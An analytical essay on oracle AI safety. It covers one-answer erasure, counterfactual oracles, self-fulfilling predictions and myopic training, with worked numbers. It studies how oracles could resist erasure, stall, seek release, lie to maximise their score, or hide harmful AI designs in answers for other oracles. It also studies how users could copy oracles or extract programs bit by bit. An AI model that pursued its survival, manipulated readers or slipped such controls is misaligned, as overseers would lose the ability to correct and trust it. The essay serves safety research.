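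If the answer may be only one bit long, and the user spends it on one decision, it secures 0.4. A cleverer question does better. Suppose each decision is between supplier A and supplier B, and each is equally likely to be the right choice. The user can ask which supplier will be right more often over all 20 decisions, and then choose that one every time. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up 11.76 times on average, so a perfect answer would gain 1.76 over guessing. An oracle that is right 90% of the time about each decision delivers 80% of that gain, or about 1.4. Longer answers can combine both methods, as in these examples:

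| Longest permitted answer | Gain if each bit settles one decision | Gain if some bits cover a group | Gain still out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 bits | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 bits | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 bits | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The 5-bit answer covers five groups of four decisions. The 10-bit answer covers five groups of three and uses its other five bits for single decisions.

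Forecasts for distant weeks are usually worse, which limits what the canteen program could gain this way. The oracle may have data on this week's roadworks but not on a strike two months away. If it is right 90% of the time about the first decision and only 60% about each later one, the 20-bit answer is worth 0.4 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.3. The program would gain 5.7 more from an oracle it could consult every week.

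A user that doesn't yet know which situations it will face can ask for a policy, meaning a rule that gives a choice for every situation. Policies vary enormously in length. If there are eight kinds of situation, and the better of two options in each kind never changes, the policy takes 8 bits. If the user instead learns a new yes-or-no fact before each decision, and the best choice depends on all the facts so far, the number of possible histories doubles with each decision. A table covering 20 such decisions takes about 2 million bits, or a quarter of a megabyte, which still fits easily into one answer. A table for 60 decisions would take more than 2 billion billion bits.

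*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment in which an oracle sends a chess player a message before every move. If the oracle could send only one message, it couldn't send a table listing the right response to every game the opponent might play. But it could send a chess program, which is a much shorter way to write down a policy for the whole game.

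### Getting another oracle

The user can therefore use its one question to ask for a replacement oracle. In the 20-decision example, asking about the first decision gains 0.4. Asking for a program that can answer the other 19 gains 7.6 if the program works, so this is the better question if the chance of success is above about 5%. Byrnes's loop, in which people ask an oracle how to build its successor, needs to happen only once. The chance may well be below 5% for a specialised oracle, since a system that predicts lorries may be unable to write software. It would be much higher for the very capable general oracles that most of the safety literature discusses.

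A user could also build a replacement from the oracle's recorded answers. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022) explains that no scheme can protect a program against copying if people can efficiently learn the program from its inputs and outputs, because a pirate could study one protected copy and send the results to everyone else. The strictest standard for one-time programs, which can be run only once, has a similar problem. According to *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, without special hardware the only programs that can meet this standard are essentially those a user could learn from a single query, so limiting them to one run doesn't protect them.

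One short answer usually reveals very little about how an oracle works. But operators who want evidence that a one-answer design is reliable have to test it, and testing a thousand oracles once each produces a thousand questions with answers. Anyone who has these records could train a substitute on them. A substitute that is right 80% of the time would be worth 19 × 0.3 = 5.7, or three quarters of what the user lost.

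Finally, the people who built the first oracle can build a second, usually for less. If a company spent 10 on an oracle to answer one exceptionally important question, and 8 of that went on research that nobody has to repeat, a second oracle would cost 2. That is well below the 7.6 it would be worth over the remaining decisions if the erasure rule covered only the original oracle. If the rule also covered the second, the company would be paying 2 for a single ordinary answer worth 0.4, so it wouldn't build it.

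Other users make rebuilding more likely. Ten companies with 19 decisions each would together gain 76 from a replacement, so a supplier could spend 30 building one and sell it to all of them at a profit, even though no single company would pay that much.

### Saving the question

An oracle that erases itself after its first answer can still run for any length of time before that answer. Suppose the user faces a decision now in which the right option is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and there is an even chance of a later decision in which the right option is worth 4 and the wrong one 0. If the oracle raises the chance of choosing correctly by 0.4, asking now gains 0.4 on average, while waiting gains 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. The user therefore waits, and has a reason to protect the oracle in the meantime.

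A 25% risk of shutdown during the wait would lower the value of waiting to 0.6. The user would still wait, but would give up to 0.2 to remove the risk. If the risk rose above 50%, waiting would be worth less than 0.4 and the user would ask at once. So if overseers announce that a shutdown is likely, the user may ask a question it would otherwise have put off.

Over many decisions, this becomes an optimal stopping problem. Suppose the stake in each of the 20 decisions is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so that the average is still 1, and the user sees each stake only when the decision arrives. The best rule is to ask when the current stake is higher than the stake the user can expect to use the oracle on if it waits. At the first decision, the user should ask only if the stake is above 1.83. This threshold gradually falls to 1 at the 19th decision, and at the last decision the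 user asks whatever the stake is. Under this rule, the oracle is worth about 0.74 instead of 0.4, and there is a 55% chance that it is still unused after six decisions.

An expiry date would shorten the wait. If the operator erased the oracle after the first decision whether or not anyone had used it, the user would ask straight away and gain 0.4 on average. But the user would then have a reason to get the expiry date postponed, because it would gain about 0.34 by doing so.

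### Limiting the length of the answer

The natural way to stop a user from getting a policy or a replacement in one answer is to keep the answer short. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of permitted answers. For example, the list could contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question could be which company's shares will do best over the next week. People should check beforehand that nothing on the list is dangerous. To allow more general answers, they could estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones.

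Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to limit the information in an oracle's answers so that it couldn't use them to escape, but this also limits what the user can get from an answer. An answer that picks one of 32 companies carries 5 bits, which is too few to hold a forecasting program.

But the limit applies to each answer separately, and answers can be combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, asked by people who trust only messages of up to 5 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, enough to select one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 answers. Some combinations could be dangerous even if every half is harmless by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they run the second.

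That precaution is meant to prevent two oracles from cooperating against the people who question them. It does much less to stop a user that wants the combined message. Computers store every program as a string of 0s and 1s, so a user can ask for any program one bit at a time through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first bit is 1. At one question per second, a million-bit program takes less than 12 days.

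Resetting the oracle between questions doesn't stop the user from assembling a program from its answers, because the user can include the bits it already has in the next question. As in Christiano's genie scheme, the user has to specify exactly which program it wants, or different answers might describe different programs.

Errors are a bigger obstacle. If the oracle is right 90% of the time, about 100,000 of the million bits will be wrong and the program almost certainly won't run. If its mistakes are independent, the user can ask for each bit 23 times and take the majority answer, which gives a better than even chance that the whole program is correct. This takes 23 million questions, or about nine months at one per second. More efficient error correction would shorten that considerably.

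In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (2018), Olle Häggström studies a related problem in which the oracle is the adversary. He asks whether an oracle that gives only yes-or-no answers, and is reset after each one, could smuggle out a dangerous message. He concludes that this may be possible in principle but remains unclear in practice, partly because the oracle would have to hide that it was answering dishonestly. A user that deliberately collects a program bit by bit doesn't have this problem, since every answer can be honest.

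Permanent erasure helps much more than a reset, because a user would need a million oracles to get a million yes-or-no answers. If the canteen company bought a new 5-bit, one-answer oracle every week, its program would collect 260 bits a year and need more than 3,800 years to reach a million. Short answers and permanent erasure therefore make it hard to extract a large program, provided that the limit on the number of answers covers every oracle the user can reach. They do little to prevent the user from getting a small policy, since one bit is enough to specify which of two suppliers to use for the next 20 weeks.

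Short answers also make the other routes more attractive. A user that gets 20 bits may have nothing left to gain, whereas a user that gets one bit still has at least 6.6 to gain from a replacement or a hidden copy. The share of an oracle's benefit that fits into a short message probably varies by task. The experiment that Miller and colleagues propose could measure this share for chess, because the oracle could send a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Miller and colleagues expect the oracle approach as a whole to work for only a short time at best.

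### People who would have to erase it

When the user is a company, the people who have to carry out the erasure are often the people who will miss the oracle's answers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, describes the pressure they are likely to face, though it discusses a different safeguard, in which AI systems only give advice and people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that companies and armies will tend to abandon this safeguard because systems that act for themselves are faster and get better results. For example, if human supervision accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

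Erasing oracles slows a company down in the same way. Say it takes nine days to build and test a new oracle, and one day to ask the question and act on the answer. A company that erases its oracle every time can make one well-informed decision every ten days, while a competitor that keeps its oracle can make ten in the same period. If the company erases its oracle and never replaces it, it can expect to get 10.4 of its 20 decisions right, while the competitor can expect to get 18 right. The managers might believe that erasure is safer and still conclude that it would put the company too far behind its competitor.

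Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow such changes, but expects the pressure to persist. The economic part of the essay relies on examples from trading, chess and military drones, which are better evidence of the pressure's direction than of its strength. Companies would find it easier to give up their oracles if all their competitors did the same. But each would have to trust the others' word, since a hidden copy on a disk is very hard to detect from outside.

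Dependence also grows as people lose skill. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of "advanced chess", in which human players used computers for help. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but later they let the computer choose most of them. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. The essay also points out that people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it, so they get less practice at spotting errors.

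Erasure can help a company keep its own skills. A company that gets one answer and then has to make 19 decisions unaided will keep its buyers, and the buyers will stay in practice. But if the company gets a new one-answer oracle every week, their skills can decline just as quickly as they would with a permanent oracle. The managers may then erase each oracle on schedule without regret, because they now depend on getting another one the next week.

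### Making evasion expensive

Someone who favours erasure can reply that it only has to make evasion difficult enough that *p* × 7.6 is less than *c*. Suppose the company destroys its code, training data and research notes, which raises the price of a second oracle from 2 to 10. A user with 19 decisions left will then give up on rebuilding, but a user with 99 left won't, because the answers would be worth 39.6. Ten companies that split the price won't give up either.

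The operator can also restrict the questions, and has to if it restricts the answers, because the question determines what an answer means. Suppose a user attaches a list of 32 plans and asks the oracle to name the company whose number matches the best plan, such as company 17 for plan 17. The oracle then chooses a plan while giving a permitted answer. Accepting only fixed questions, such as which of two suppliers to use on Thursday, can block both this trick and requests for replacement oracles. Questions that are useful for many decisions are harder to block because they look ordinary. For example, any buyer might ask which supplier will be more reliable over the next 20 weeks.

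Copying is harder when independent parties hold the secrets. *One-Time Programs made Practical* describes a protocol by Kitamura and colleagues that replaces the self-destructing memory device with several such parties. It uses secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that no single holder can read it. Together, the parties give the user the key it selected and delete the other one. This works as long as they don't collude.

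Custodians could hold an oracle in a similar way. If the user has a 30% chance of persuading a lone custodian to hand over a copy, an attempt is worth up to 0.3 × 7.6 = 2.28. If the user must persuade three custodians who decide independently, the chance falls to 2.7% and the attempt is worth only about 0.2. This reduction depends on their independence. Three managers at the canteen company would all worry about the same competitor, so an argument that persuaded one would probably persuade the others, and the chance could be close to 30% again. Good custodians would therefore be people with no use for the forecasts.

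All of this costs money. *One-Time Programs made Practical* reports that Järvinen and colleagues recommended a hardware version of one-time programs only for "truly security-critical applications" because it was expensive to deploy and run. A forecast worth £180 wouldn't pay for independent custodians either. They make sense mainly for an oracle whose single answer is extremely valuable, and people will try hardest to copy or rebuild an oracle like that.

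## What erasure does to the oracle's own incentives

The reasons to resist erasure discussed so far have been the user's. The oracle may also have a stake in its own erasure, but only if it has goals, and people disagree about whether an oracle needs any.

### Whether an oracle wants anything

Yudkowsky thinks an oracle needs goals, and in *Dreams of Friendliness* he explains why people tend to overlook this. When someone asks "What time is it?" and a person answers "7:30", answering doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. But it depends on a watch the person chose to buy and on skills they began learning as an infant. Because people don't notice this effort, they imagine that a system could answer questions without it. Yudkowsky worries that a search powerful enough to find superhuman answers could also lead to results nobody intended, such as a universe full of tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

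The opposite view is based on how engineers build predictors. They collect past cases, adjust a model until its predictions match what happened, and apply it to new cases. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) that the model's answers can't affect the outcomes it trains on. After deployment, it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, whether or not they do. It also stops receiving rewards, so its "utility" is then a kind of fiction, but Everitt and colleagues still find it useful because a trained system tends to act as if it were pursuing its training reward.

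Training also tends to remove clumsy scheming, because a model that sometimes gave up accuracy to influence events would make worse predictions about past cases, and training would correct it. A model that can tell training from deployment could avoid this correction by predicting accurately until it had a chance to influence something. But training gives a model no obvious reason to develop such a plan.

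Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to make this case formally. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. To get one, they propose never using the consequences of a deployed prediction as a training signal. They would also label most text as somebody's claim rather than as fact. "I don't want to be switched off" would then be evidence about its writer, which should make the model less likely to imitate it. *AI Safety* raises the same concern, suggesting that imitation of human drives could explain why some models protect other models from shutdown.

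Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. The proof assumes this rarity, which they support by argument rather than measurement. They also specify what the labelling of text must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

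Experiments could help settle the matter for particular models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that outputting a certain garbage string would alter its own computer to its advantage, then checking whether it outputs the string. A predictor that has no goals should have no reason to output it.

If an oracle really wants nothing, erasure can't change its incentives. The rest of the argument therefore concerns oracles that do want something.

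### An oracle that expects to be destroyed

An oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions has a reason to slant its current answer to gain more reward on later questions. If it is certain to be erased after one answer, it no longer has this reason. Ord's reset was meant to have much the same effect.

However, an oracle's answer remains after the oracle is erased. If the oracle's goal is to make a particular supplier fail, that answer can still damage the supplier. Giving only one answer does limit the oracle's methods, because it can't earn trust with a hundred honest answers before giving a dishonest one.

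If the oracle values its own survival, erasure can make it more dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a deliberately pessimistic model in which an oracle chooses from a list of outputs. Most end the episode, but at least one persuades people to release the oracle. Release earns the highest reward, so an oracle that maximises reward will choose such an output.

Their model leaves out what happens to the oracle after an honest answer, which matters for erasure. Suppose an oracle values a correct answer at 1 and its continued existence at 10. It can answer honestly or try to talk its way out, which works 20% of the time. If it fails, the operators destroy the oracle.

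| Design | Value of an honest answer | Value of trying to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Operators keep an oracle that answers well | 1 + 10 = 11 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Operators destroy the oracle after any answer | 1 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

The permanent oracle answers honestly because good work keeps it running. The one-answer oracle tries to escape, and would try at any chance of success above 10%.

If its first answer triggers the erasure, the one-answer oracle could also stall by repeatedly asking for more data or claiming that the question is ambiguous. Erasing it at a deadline, whether or not it has answered, would make stalling pointless, but it would still have the same reason to seek release.

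Erasure can give an oracle and its user a shared interest in getting around the operators. In the 20-decision example, the user loses 7.6 when a one-answer oracle disappears after its first answer. An oracle could therefore answer honestly and add instructions for copying itself, and both would gain if the user followed them. A user that is saving its question for a more important decision also won't object if the oracle stalls.

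None of this applies to an oracle with an episodic reward, which depends only on the current question. But such an oracle can still have a reason to influence the world, because its answer may affect whether that answer turns out to be correct.

### Answers that make themselves true

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, so the company goes bankrupt and the oracle earns its reward for a correct prediction. Destroying the oracle immediately afterwards would not change its incentive to make such a prediction, because it would already have earned the reward.

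People sometimes change their behaviour in ways that make an AI's predictions come true. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose one box or two in a version of Newcomb's problem. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because people changed their behaviour, but its accuracy stayed about the same when it always predicted one box. Part of the effect may reflect sensible choices, since a person who expects the AI to predict two boxes should also expect the closed box to be empty.

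An oracle that maximises its score may even have a reason to lie. Suppose a supplier has a 30% chance of failing this year if nobody makes a prediction. When the oracle announces a probability of failure, customers leave, and each percentage point it announces adds half a point to the real risk. The only announcement that matches the resulting risk is 60%, because 30% + ½ × 60% = 60%.

Suppose the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. Announcing 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Announcing 100% raises the real risk to 80%, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. The oracle does best by announcing certain failure, which it doesn't believe, and the announcement raises the supplier's risk from 30% to 80%.

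*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) provides terms for the two answers. The 60% answer is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the oracle believes given that it makes that prediction. The 100% answer is performatively optimal, meaning it has the highest expected score. A different scoring rule can reduce the gap between them, but with more than two possible outcomes the gap can only shrink so far. Even closing it completely wouldn't help the supplier much, since announcing 60% doubles the supplier's original risk.

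A question can also have several fixed points. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announced 10%, 80% or 90%, that number would become the true probability. Under the squared penalty, 10% and 90% have equal expected penalties of 0.09, while 80% has 0.16. An oracle that cares only about its score would therefore be indifferent between telling the founder that she will probably fail and that she will probably succeed. Its choice would set her company's chance of success, which she never asked it to do.

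Armstrong and O'Rourke built a simple numerical example for their experiment. A company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of the profit that the oracle predicts. If the company would have made 6 on its own, predicting 6 produces a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Predicting 7.8 produces 8.88, and predicting 8.88 produces about 9.53. The prediction *p* comes true only if

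*p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*

so *p* = 4.2/0.4 = 10.5. An oracle that wants its published prediction to be accurate will therefore add 75% to the company's profit. This sounds harmless, but an oracle could produce losses in the same way.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

One way to stop an oracle from gaining by manipulating its readers is to shut it down, with no reward, before anyone reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the oracle then also gains nothing by giving a useful answer, so this design is safe but worthless.

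A counterfactual oracle restores the incentive to be accurate. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer, and then people read it. Occasionally, in a hidden-answer event, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the actual outcome, and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

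Let *F* be the quantity that the question asks about, such as a company's profit, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. Let *I* be 1 in a hidden-answer event and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. If hidden-answer events have probability ε, the oracle's expected reward is

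E[*R*] = ε × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | hidden]

The factor ε shrinks every reward in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The oracle can ignore every case in which people read its answer.

A common proper scoring rule is *S* = −(*F* − *o*)². The expected squared error in a hidden-answer event splits into two parts:

E[(*F* − *o*)² | hidden] = Var(*F* | hidden) + (E[*F* | hidden] − *o*)²

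The variance measures how unpredictable *F* is. Since nobody reads *o* in these cases, *o* can't change the variance or the expected value of *F*. The oracle can reduce only the last term, which is zero when *o* = E[*F* | hidden], so its best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. If people did read it, both terms could depend on *o*, and the oracle might do better by changing *F* than by predicting it.

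The squared error belongs to a larger family of scoring rules:

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

Here *g* can be any smooth, strictly convex function, meaning its graph curves upwards. If *F* has expected value *m*, the expected score is the height at *m* of the tangent to the graph of *g* at *o*. The graph lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when *o* = *m*. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the squared-error rule plus *F*², a term the oracle can't influence in a hidden-answer event.

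*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* explains the design as switching between two modes. In read mode, the answer affects the world, but the world doesn't affect the reward. In reward mode, the world affects the reward, but the answer doesn't affect the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

An oracle that wants a supplier to fail can pursue that goal even if the operators permanently erase it before anyone reads its answer. A counterfactual oracle's reward gives it no reason to make the supplier fail, provided that the reward is the only thing it pursues.

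Users lose some answers under this design. If the canteen program loses 1% of its forecasts, each worth £180, it loses an average of £1.80 a week. The loss is more serious for a one-answer oracle, whose owner may have paid for a single vital answer. A hospital that built one to trace a deadly outbreak would have a 1% chance of learning nothing.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using the profit rule above. Without a published prediction, the companies would make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company in question, and it learned only from hidden-answer events.

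Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the oracle's mean squared error against the number of these events, separately for hidden and published answers. The error for hidden answers went to zero as the oracle learned what each company would earn without a prediction. The error for published answers did not, because publishing them changed the profits.

The profit rule determines how large the remaining error should be. After perfect training, the oracle predicts a company's base profit *b*, and publishing this prediction raises the profit to 1.3*b*. The error is 0.3*b*, so the company with a base profit of 6 earns 1.8 more than predicted. The mean squared error over all 26 companies is about 19, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.4.

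The experiment confirms, in a very simple setting, that the design works as its mathematics predicts. The network had no way to manipulate anyone and no plan to escape, so the experiment can't show that the design would restrain an oracle that had both.

The published predictions were wrong about the amounts but still ranked the companies correctly. Rankings are less reliable if people always read the answer and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose such an oracle only has to name the most profitable company, and naming a company raises its profit by 30%. A company with a base profit of 20 would rise to 26 and overtake the company with 25. The oracle could make any of the top six companies the correct answer by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking such oracles questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

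### Questions a counterfactual oracle can't answer well

An automatic system has to be able to check the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after a hidden-answer event. The canteen program's question about a late lorry is easier to check, but the company must still find out when the lorry arrives, even if it placed the order elsewhere.

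The design also requires that people not put the same question to another oracle after an answer is hidden. Suppose a company's base profit is 6 and investors always ask a new oracle whenever an answer is hidden. The first oracle can foresee that they will eventually read some oracle's prediction. If it expects that prediction to be 6, its own best answer is 7.8. If every oracle in the series reasons this way, the only prediction they can all agree on is 10.5, the self-fulfilling one that the design was supposed to avoid.

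A ban on asking again would be hard to enforce, because it would restrain the people who most want an answer. Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) that operators could rephrase the question or split it into smaller ones. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the design, proposed telling the oracle to assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be predicting a very rare and strange situation. If 1% of answers are hidden, three in a row are hidden only one time in a million, and by then the user would probably be frustrated enough to behave oddly. He preferred to hide answers less often.

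Finally, the oracle describes a world in which nobody knows its answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that anyone who reads the answer is no longer in that world. If an outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer can be wrong for its reader. For example, the founder may learn how her startup would do if nobody had seen a forecast, but she and her investors have now seen one.

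This can be an advantage for warnings. Holtman (2021) observes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. The canteen company needs a forecast that a kitchen will run out of rice if nobody acts, even though buying more rice will make it false.

When the reader does need to know what will happen after they read the answer, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes that the oracle report a range chosen by a fixed rule. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the fixed point that people would reach by repeatedly asking for an updated prediction. For the company with a base profit of 6, it would be 6 to 10.5. The rule deliberately leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it may produce a range too wide to be useful, and it relies on the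 oracle to estimate honestly how people would react to each possible report.

### Separate oracles that help one another

A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that gives the same manipulative answer to every question, so that sooner or later somebody reads it and releases the oracle. Armstrong replied that the oracle's reward is episodic. If people are going to read an answer, the episode ends before they read it, so the oracle gains nothing from a later release. The commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that engineers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can make that reward episodic and train the oracle accordingly.

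This reply deals with an oracle that plans for its own future, but it doesn't answer another commenter's objection. An oracle might reason that if it gives a manipulative answer, similar oracles in the past probably did so too. One of them may already have gained power and may free the rest in the moments before they are shut down. The oracle's answer can't cause the earlier ones, but it is evidence about them, as one twin's choice can be evidence about the other's. Buying a new one-answer oracle every week would create such a series of similar oracles.

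Armstrong later conceded in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that two counterfactual oracles could help each other without communicating. Each would hide a design for a harmful AI in its answer, and that AI would give the other oracle the maximum reward. The oracle could put the design in the answer's least significant digits, so that the answer loses little accuracy.

Suppose each oracle's answer is hidden 1% of the time, independently of the other's, and an honest oracle averages 0.8 out of 1 on hidden answers. When the stock-price oracle's answer is hidden, people read the crop oracle's answer 99% of the time. If that answer contains a working design that somebody builds, the stock-price oracle gets the full reward of 1. Its average on hidden answers then rises from 0.8 to 0.998 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.8).

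The crop oracle gains in the same way if the stock-price oracle also includes a design. But an oracle that treats the other's answer as already settled has no reason to include one, because people read its own answer only when its reward is zero. An oracle has a reason to include a design only if it thinks the other will choose as it does. Armstrong says that oracles that reason this way won't automatically try to create a harmful AI, because whether they do also depends on their incentives and on the operators' precautions.

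Destroying each oracle doesn't prevent such an exchange, because the designs are in the answers. An episodic reward doesn't prevent it either, because each oracle is still pursuing a reward for its current question. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested having each oracle imagine a world in which every process that reasons as it does outputs nothing. That would break the link between the oracles, but each one would have to recognise every such process, which may be hard.

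Counterfactual oracles can undermine one another even if all are honest. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its answer but expects people to read the other's. In the company example, two such oracles would agree only if both predicted 10.5. Destroying one would not help, because the other's prediction would still influence the profit.

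### What training would produce

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design requires operators to hide some real answers. Holtman proposes a version in which answers are hidden only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. The oracle works out which answer would be most accurate if people saw a blank screen, and displays that answer on the real one. The hospital would always get its answer, so nobody would be tempted to ask again.

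But the oracle then has no direct evidence about what people do when they see a blank screen. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design provides that evidence by hiding some answers at random. Holtman suggests using records of what people did after receiving answers to other questions, since people learn no more about lorries from an answer about rice than from a blank screen. This seems reasonable for lorries but less so for a question about a bank collapse, because people who expected an answer and saw nothing might panic. Holtman also warns that the answers become harder to interpret if people who see a blank screen routinely consult another oracle.

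Rubi and Johannes mainly consider an oracle that learns from historical data, in which its predictions never affected the outcomes. Many policies would fit such data equally well and differ only once people act on the oracle's answers, so training doesn't determine which one the oracle learns. The policies below follow their distinctions, with the answers each would give for the company that would have earned 6.

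| Policy that fits the training data | What the oracle does when people will read its answer | What permanent erasure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict as if the answer had no effect | Predicts 6 | Nothing |
| Report an answer that stays true after people read it | Predicts 10.5 | Nothing |
| Maximise the score on this question | Steers the outcome if that makes it easier to predict | Nothing |
| Maximise total accuracy over all questions | Encourages a rapid stream of easy questions | Leaves no later questions to influence, but gives the oracle a reason to prevent its erasure |
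| Minimise total error over all questions | Discourages people from asking | Suits the oracle, which would rather not answer at all |
| Act on the assumption that similar oracles will choose alike | May use its answer to help them | Little, if similar oracles exist or will replace it |

Permanent erasure mainly affects the two policies that involve a total, and it makes one of them more dangerous. An oracle that wants to maximise its total accuracy gives up every later reward when it answers, so it has a reason to seek release or to stall. Checking its accuracy on past data wouldn't reveal this, because all six policies would score equally well.

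Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training methods produce an oracle that considers each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee this or to test for it. They also see some reason to expect an oracle to report honestly rather than maximise its score, because it has to estimate the probabilities in either case and honest reporting needs no further calculation. They think the safest kind of oracle, which ignores every effect of its answers, is unlikely to arise by default. Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic, proposing a particular training process and arguing that few of the predictors it produces would be dangerous.

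Random hidden-answer events would remove some of this uncertainty, because they train the oracle on the situation it should be predicting, but they are slow. If 1% of answers are hidden, operators need about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training cases, and they can't use each case until its outcome is known. A one-answer oracle can't learn from its own hidden answer, because it no longer exists when the result arrives. Its operators would have to train earlier versions and keep what those versions had learned, so they couldn't erase everything.

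## Changing what the agent wants instead of destroying the oracle

Destroying an oracle doesn't change the canteen program's goal, so the program still has a use for forecasts. Engineers could instead change the program so that it places no value on future access to the oracle, or change the oracle so that it places no value on its own survival. In the 20-decision example, an ordinary program would give up 2 to remove a 25% risk of losing its oracle. The last column shows how much the program would give up under each of five designs.

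| Design | Rule | What it can change | Most the program would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted training | Only the current decision counts | The user, the oracle or both | 0 |
| Boxed agent | Rewards stop when the door opens | The oracle | 2 |
| Utility indifference | The agent receives exactly what a loss would take from it | The user, the oracle or both | 0 |
| Same-length preferences | The agent has no preference between histories of different lengths | The user | 0, if the rule can cover the loss of a tool |
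| Scientist AI | Training rewards only accurate prediction | The oracle | 2 |

### Rewarding only the current decision

γ is the weight that the program gives the next decision relative to the present one. If γ is 0, continued access to the oracle is worth nothing to the program, however accurate the oracle is. The program then has no reason to hide a copy of the oracle, look for a replacement or save a one-answer oracle for a bigger decision, because these actions help only with later decisions. Permanent erasure does not remove the program's reasons for taking them.

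The program still wants an answer to its current question. If the overseers are about to switch the oracle off before it answers, the program would give up as much as 0.4 to delay them.

Engineers can apply the same rule to the oracle by giving it an episodic reward, but an agent that plans a year ahead will still try just as hard to protect the oracle.

But a short-sighted program plans badly. Suppose a supplier offers to fix the price of rice for £100 now, which would save the company £30 a week for the next ten weeks. The company would gain £200 after paying the fee, but a program with a γ of 0 counts only the £100 and turns down the offer.

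*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a related result about agents facing their own shutdown. Under certain conditions, an agent patient enough to be useful will give up something now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and a more patient agent will give up more. Patience makes the canteen program better at buying rice but also more likely to interfere with Friday's shutdown.

### Leaving the long view to an overseer

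Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of planning without a patient agent. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An overseer predicts how useful each action will be later on and adds an approval score to the agent's immediate reward. In situation *s*, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

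Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval. The agent's γ is still 0, so any concern for the future has to come from the overseer. If a buyer at the canteen company sees that the rice contract is a good deal and gives it an approval score above 100, the program signs it.

The program will protect its oracle under the same conditions. A buyer might approve of paying the licence fee early but would be very unlikely to approve of tampering with the shutdown. The program therefore has a reason to prefer the honest method, provided the buyer understands what each action does.

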